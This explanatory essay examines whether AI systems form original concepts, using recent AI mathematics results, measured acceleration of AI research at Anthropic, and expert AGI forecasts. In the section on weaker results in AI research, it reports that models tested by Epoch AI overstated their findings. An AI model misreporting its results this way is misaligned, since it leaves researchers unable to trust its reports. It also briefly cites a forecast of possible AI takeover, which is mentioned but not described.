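OpenAI's model found the proof in a single run, and people then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the writing. The mathematicians simplified the argument. Sawin, for example, saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many. Work from the 1960s implies that the number systems exist, and coding theorists had already used them to construct well-spaced points in many dimensions.

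The nine disagreed somewhat about how original the result was. Arul Shankar read a record of the model's reasoning and noticed that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although almost everyone believed the conjecture. It went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it found the right one. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he saw the construction. A person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory to find it, and few people met all of these conditions.

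Jacob Tsimerman came close to finding a counterexample. He had looked in systems of bounded degree and considered letting the degree grow, but that seemed too hard to control. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right experts, if asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

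Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's originality by the length of the shortest hint that lets an expert reconstruct it. An expert can always find a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hint. This resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with an expert in place of the universal machine. A 10-bit hint saves the expert from trying about a thousand possibilities, and a 30-bit hint about a billion.

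For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. Choosing between a proof and a counterexample takes one bit, though this bit was worth more than usual because the answer was so unexpected. Gowers guesses that the hints are fairly short in total. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer hint, because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

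By this measure, the model's new combination was not very far from known ideas, though people had missed it for 80 years. The measure also casts doubt on the idea that forming concepts is different in kind from combining them. If a new concept is a hint that takes many bits to state, the two differ only in degree, and better search could gradually make up the difference. Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

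*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another AI system that later arrived independently at the same central construction. It was a group of agents that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and passed on partial results, objections and failed attempts over 15 rounds. By Benson-Tilsen's definition, an idea can be originary even if somebody else had it first, so this counts in the agents' favour. But part of research is choosing a problem that is ready to be solved, and the researchers chose this one after OpenAI's model had solved it.

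### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. His friend Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem. The conjecture is about rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) can be undone by a similar rule that subtracts y². The conjecture was that a rule of the same kind can undo the original whenever a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, has the same non-zero value everywhere. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check and very unlikely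 to have been found by brute force.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, more than 370 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

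People had more influence on some other results. OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe in *After Math* the dispute that followed over how much credit people and machines deserved. Tao (2026) notes in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that related work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster built on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In such cases, a person may have supplied most of what Gowers would count as a hint.

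The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that the error in estimating the number of primes below x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result on a related question. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude.

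*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the main idea, which extends a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. In outline, Stepanov's method counts the solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

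Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. The proof imitates one with a chain of theta lifts, which are a known way of turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain whose length is the square root of the range of numbers involved, so the chain for numbers up to a million would have 1,000 theta lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

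By his account, he planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right situation to apply them to, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist, attributes Alpöge's run of successes partly to skill in directing AI and partly to better models and more computing power in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, but does not know how much to credit to each.

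The proof is certainly correct, but people don't yet understand it. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three results announced the same day.

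Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether the proof contains new concepts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's impression that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which sounds like combining existing ideas on a very large scale. But if Alpöge's description is accurate, Claude also used a deep new analogy, treating a long chain of theta lifts as a substitute for repeated roots, which no human number theorist had managed to use in this way.

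### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right that fluent debate could come before original mathematics. LLMs could discuss almost any subject by 2023, but in 2025 Demski still found basic errors when he asked them for new proofs. The gap lasted only a few years, and developers closed it with systems built on the same foundation as GPT-3. The situation he called weird has not arisen. Instead, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before it could pass Steven Byrnes's test for AGI, which is to build a billion-dollar company by itself.

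Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof. Yudkowsky wrote that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research.

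Benson-Tilsen's position is harder to evaluate. He warned that LLMs would look best on tasks that are short, clearly scorable and well represented in their data, and that important abilities show up elsewhere. A proof is clearly scorable, so he could conclude that finding one takes less general intelligence than we thought. That is reasonable for any single result, but if he treated every success this way, his view would predict nothing. His claim that LLMs cannot use new analogies that humans could is testable, and it has held up poorly in mathematics.

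Solving problems is also only part of mathematics. Tao wrote in September 2026 that an AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. People often invent concepts while struggling with a hard problem, and those concepts can be more valuable than the answer. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says many mathematicians in his area work on long research programmes instead of separate problems, and that AI had made little difference to them by May. Choosing definitions and building theories would test whether an AI can form concepts better than solving problems does. Gowers guesses that AI will soon do both well too.

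### Weaker results in AI research

Epoch AI tested a different kind of originality in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

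In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the people who had done the original research rejected both results.

Mathematical answers are easy to check, which explains the contrast with mathematics better than a weaker model does. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on easy checking, and after training, easy checking lets a program pick out a rare success from many failed attempts. A weaker model cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5 also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

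This explains Kirgis and colleagues' result fairly well, since no program can decide whether an open-ended study is worth publishing. It explains Epoch AI's result less well, because a program can score a training method. But each score requires an expensive experiment, so the model can try far fewer ideas, and the score, unlike the result of a proof check, depends partly on luck. Suppose a model tries 100 changes that do nothing, and chance typically moves each result by about one point. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than the original. A researcher who believed that number would write an overstated report, as the two models did.

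Reporting also exaggerates the contrast. Epoch AI published its models' failures, while most failed proof attempts never become public. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. Even in OpenAI's October release, the model seems to have made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems.

The ensemble view predicts the unevenness between fields, while the rapid improvement within mathematics fits the layered view better. Supporters of the missing-core view can point out that the problems have always come from someone other than the AI, such as Erdős, Riemann or a company with a list of 4,000 problems. A person with good research judgement can tell that an idea is promising long before anyone can check it. If LLMs lack that judgement, their success should continue to depend on having an easy way to test ideas. If they have a weak form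 of it, results like Epoch AI's should improve steadily on methods that the models have not seen.

### Models trained on old texts

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder version of Epoch AI's experiment. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

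The date is well chosen because many of the pieces existed, but nobody had the concept of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein had published special relativity and noticed that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Yet Einstein's 1911 calculation of how much the sun would bend starlight gave only about half the correct amount. A model that reached the full theory would have formed a major concept that was not in its data, and testers could recognise the answer because they already know it.

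Researchers have trained models on old texts, though on a much smaller scale. Economic historians at the University of Zurich and their colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights. They trained one version on 80 billion tokens from before 1913, mainly so historians could question a model that had no information about later events. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English texts published before 1931.

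They also tested whether talkie could learn to program from a few examples in its prompt, although its training texts were older than the digital computer. It solved a few very simple problems, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to an example, and did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text. This is evidence, though weak, that in-context learning extends to a subject outside the training data, but these problems are far easier than deriving a theory of gravity.

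The 1911 test would be hard to run fairly. Scanned books often contain later introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date, so some knowledge from after 1911 could end up in the training data. Post-training might add more, because modern people or AI models would write the examples. The question could also reveal too much of the answer. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space would, in Gowers's terms, supply most of the hint.

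The shortage of old text is a more basic problem. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 80 billion tokens would have an average prediction error of about 2.05, compared with about 2.00 for GPT-3. These figures are only a rough guide, since old books differ from the text used to derive the formula and developers could train on them several times. But a model trained on text up to 1911 might fail because it was no better than GPT-3, even if current methods could succeed with more data. Failure would therefore be weak evidence that a core is missing. Success without leaks or hints would be hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot form concepts. Researchers could start with smaller discoveries from the years after the cutoff, then try larger ones to see how far each model gets.

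## The record of progress and what experts infer from it

Most forecasts of AGI start from how fast AI has improved so far. If current systems lack a core, progress should eventually level off, then jump when somebody finds it. If they already have the essential mechanism, progress should be fairly steady and speed up whenever developers add something important, such as a new kind of training. The record since 2023 looks more like the second pattern, which the layered view predicts. But it is weaker evidence about future discoveries than many forecasters assume.

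### Benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the pace of progress rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

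Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent acceleration was real. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months. For three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

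This is what the layered view predicts when developers add a new kind of training. But the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. A supporter of the ensemble view could say that progress sped up in one group of abilities and not in another. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could have gone unnoticed.

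### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the method. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A three-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person three hours, not that it works for three hours.

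Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists the horizons of several well-known models. The last column gives the doubling time these figures imply.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

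Comparisons between single models are noisy, but the longer record also shows faster growth. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, while Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration beginning in October 2024.

By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, but METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need to replace a programmer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, and had based their own forecasts on time horizons.

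### METR's study of Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

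Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards on the company's own version of the Epoch index. That is a speed-up of 1.9 times, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

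When METR included other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its rapid progress was catching up, and 1.4 is more accurate. If the other companies had tuned their older models more closely to these benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

A total can also grow at an increasing rate when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so overall growth rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If one company starts with nine times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first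 year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Progress in the best AI model could speed up in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

The record also leaves some doubt about whether progress sped up or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in spring 2026, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump, which credits human research rather than AI assistance. The company interviewed the people responsible but won't publish the details. A large, unexplained gain from a human idea fits the layered view if the idea was one more addition to existing methods. Such secrecy also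 means that a company could find something more fundamental without outsiders learning what it was.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters disagree about what a doubled pace implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that individual researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Her argument has three steps:

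1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally supplies half, and growth in compute stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Better methods depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
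3. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each new one takes more work, so keeping up the faster pace now requires a speed-up of perhaps 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Tadepalli (2026) finds such figures implausible in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

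He also questions the assumption that only the researchers' work sped up. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute for experiments, and METR excluded only training compute. He estimates that doubling the usual growth rate of compute for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

Tadepalli's objections are good reasons to doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but not that the acceleration happened. For the core hypothesis, the cause matters less than what is accelerating. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had already argued in his debate with Abram Demski that if the companies are working on the wrong thing, it makes little difference that they now do it three times as fast.

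### Why a smooth trend cannot rule out a jump

A trend line summarises the scores of systems that people have already built, so it would show no sign of a very different kind of learner before someone discovered it. The smooth progress of LLMs therefore doesn't contradict Byrnes, who expects such a discovery.

The lack of a discovery so far is weak evidence against the existence of a core. Suppose that a core exists and that there is a 5% chance each year that somebody finds it. The chance of ten years without a discovery is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If no core exists, the chance is 100%. Someone who started out thinking that both possibilities were equally likely should therefore lower their estimate that a core exists from 50% to about 37% after ten years without a discovery.

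The missing-core view also predicts that current methods will level off, which is easier to test. Demski once argued that LLMs had moved from primary-school writing in 2018 to graduate-school knowledge in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from data that people produce. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument. But AI has since gone beyond what people had managed in mathematics, at least, so no ceiling has appeared at the human level where answers are easy to check.

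A plateau would not settle the question either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, GPT-4 had spent longer at the top of the index than any other model. Progress then sped up because of a new kind of training. Supporters of the missing-core view therefore need to say how long a plateau must last to count as evidence, while those who favor the layered view need to say how many additions they would accept before admitting that one was a new core.

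### Fixing failings one by one

Demski bases his case for continued progress on companies' ability to change methods and try again, rather than on extrapolating a trend. He takes the addition of human feedback, and later of reasoning models, as evidence that companies can change direction when a method stops yielding improvements. They can also retry without limit, because a failed experiment uses up money and time but does not prevent another attempt. Researchers therefore do not need a complete theory of intelligence if they can keep finding and fixing failings.

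Benson-Tilsen's reply that such repairs never make a system creative depends on his belief that the missing ideas are rare. In his view, most researchers never have one, a lucky researcher has one in a lifetime, and only the greatest have several. He thinks such ideas require a long struggle with a problem, so ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many.

Unlimited retries are most useful when a failure gives a clear signal and a small change can improve the result. The ARC-AGI puzzles fit this description, and developers went from near-zero to near-perfect scores on each version. Learning a job over several months fits less well, because each trial is slow and the reason for a failure may be unclear. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with practice, and found that they struggled to learn from experience.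 If models master EBR-bench only after training on similar games, Benson-Tilsen's objection will look stronger. If a fix for one slow task also helped with unrelated ones, Demski's method would have produced something close to a missing idea without anyone looking for it.

In 2025, Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60%, meaning a machine powerful enough to improve itself without limit. Benson-Tilsen thought the current companies' work had less than a 4% chance of producing one by then. The yearly chance Demski gives falls sharply after 2030 because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on computers for much longer, so his confidence depends partly on continued investment. Benson-Tilsen spreads his estimate over a much longer period because he sees no good evidence of how many ideas are missing.

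### When a new paradigm might arrive

Scott Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that LLMs will never become AGI. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he asks how long we should expect to wait for an advance as large as the transformer, which appeared in 2017. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last such advance came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

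t/(t + T).

With T = 9, the chance is 25% (3/12) within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, T is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He points out that people who think LLMs are enough often expect AGI in three to five years too. Needing a new paradigm is therefore no reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI soon.

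The formula follows from assuming that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances. The fraction of the gap that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The whole gap lasts T/u years, so it ends within t years from now if u is at least T/(t + T). The chance of that is 1 − T/(t + T), which is t/(t + T).

That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing else, but it sometimes fails badly. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 75% chance of an equally large advance by 2021, but on Alexander's account none had arrived by 2026. In 2009, 42 years after the previous advance on his list, it would have given only a 7% chance of a new paradigm within three years, just before deep learning took off.

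The answer also depends on which advances count. If step-by-step reasoning in 2024 was as important as the transformer, T is 2 and the chance of another such advance within three years is 60%. If only deep learning was important enough, the chance is 16%. The rule also gives the chance of any advance of a certain size, which may not be the one that intelligence needs. If Benson-Tilsen is right that several ideas are missing, the wait could be much longer. If three are missing and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that all three arrive by then is under 2%.

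Alexander raises two objections and answers both. The first is that researchers may already have found the easiest ideas. He answers that the number of researchers usually grows enough to compensate, and that AIs doing research will soon add to it. The second is that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. He answers that most of that time went into building bigger systems, and that companies already have the computers they would need for a successor.

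Both answers are plausible, but his view that companies will turn to a new paradigm only when scaling stalls weakens the calculation. If he is right, fewer people are looking for a new paradigm than the growth of the field suggests, and the chance of finding one should be lower until progress slows. His rule is best used as a rough guard against overconfidence, since it gives a 25% chance within three years but also a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years.

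### Byrnes's expectation of a sudden takeoff

Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue from wherever LLMs stop, at about the same rate. Byrnes expects something much more abrupt. His upper estimate is 30 person-years between the first impressive results and superintelligence. A company with 300 researchers could do that much work in about five weeks if they can divide it efficiently.

Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*. In one month of that scenario, 330,000 copies of an AI researcher think at 57 times human speed, doing about 1.6 million person-years of work. He wonders what those researchers would be doing each day. One reply is that the total is misleading, because thousands of researchers working at once get in one another's way. By one estimate, the month's work would equal what a team of 100 people could do in about 250 years. That is still 25,000 person-years, hundreds of times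 Byrnes's upper estimate.

Another reply is that AI research today does take this much effort. Companies employ hundreds of excellent researchers who run huge numbers of experiments, most of which lead nowhere. An AI that was good only at this kind of trial and error might need millions of person-years too. The two estimates may therefore describe different kinds of research, since *AI 2027* assumes that today's methods continue, while Byrnes assumes that a simple learner does most of the remaining work by itself.

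If he is right, the trends in this section would give no warning. A model with the new algorithm might perform worse than LLMs until shortly before it overtook them, because much less engineering would have gone into it. His view is therefore hard to refute by watching progress, but he also cannot cite the acceleration at Anthropic as support, since it came from improving the kind of system he thinks will be replaced.

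### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The survey question was about scaling up, so the result doesn't establish that most experts think something fundamental is missing, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who holds the layered view could also answer "unlikely" if they expected AGI to need better memory or a new stage of training. Respondents may also have differed on what AGI is and what counts as a current approach. The survey came out before most of the progress described in this section, so it is better evidence of opinion at the time than of opinion now.

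The best-known individual forecasters disagree widely. The most optimistic run the companies that build LLMs:

- **Demis Hassabis**, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He sets a high standard, which is the full range of human cognitive abilities.
- **Shane Legg**, DeepMind's co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to a November 2026 report on Digg. As the name suggests, this is a lower standard than Hassabis's.
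- **Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

Their companies benefit when investors believe that AGI is near. But several prominent sceptics have also staked money or a career on their views. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded a company to develop a different approach. Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence depends on finding new ideas, said in November 2025 that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. Richard Sutton made his name as a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from the results of their own actions. He argued in September 2025 that LLMs were a dead end because they learn from what people have written instead.

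These interests do not all favour one side, and they are a reason to examine the arguments behind a forecast. Sutton's objection, for instance, is stronger against pretraining than against reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which models learn from the results of their attempts. It still applies to tasks that a program cannot check.

Some people with less at stake have changed their minds. In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that after METR's study, he expected superintelligence by 2030. The safety researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

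### How the same evidence leads to different dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a predicted date depends on the method. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the time horizon such an AI would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months without any change in how fast models improve.

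In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's study to predict when AI will be better at AI research than the best human researchers (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave a predicted date in the second half of 2027, while extending the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the estimated speed-up, gave February 2027, or a later date if they also assumed that the speed-up had been only a factor of 1.2 in May.

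All six authors now expect such an AI researcher at some point in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic is progressing faster but doubts that the second milestone would soon follow the first. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings cannot settle how soon the second milestone would follow.

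Another disagreement is over whether each improvement will speed up the next. If today's pace continues, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If improvements do speed up later ones, the group's model gives four to five years' worth. Globaia notes that METR's data fit both possibilities.

For example, if AGI would score 58 points above today's best model on the capabilities index, it would arrive in almost four years at 15 points a year, and in two years at 29. If the pace started at 29 points a year and doubled after the first year, it would take eighteen months. But nobody knows whether any score on the index corresponds to AGI. People who think that current systems lack a core do not believe any score does, so they cannot get a date from the pace of progress. They have to rely on rules like Alexander's, which gives even odds of a new paradigm by 2035.
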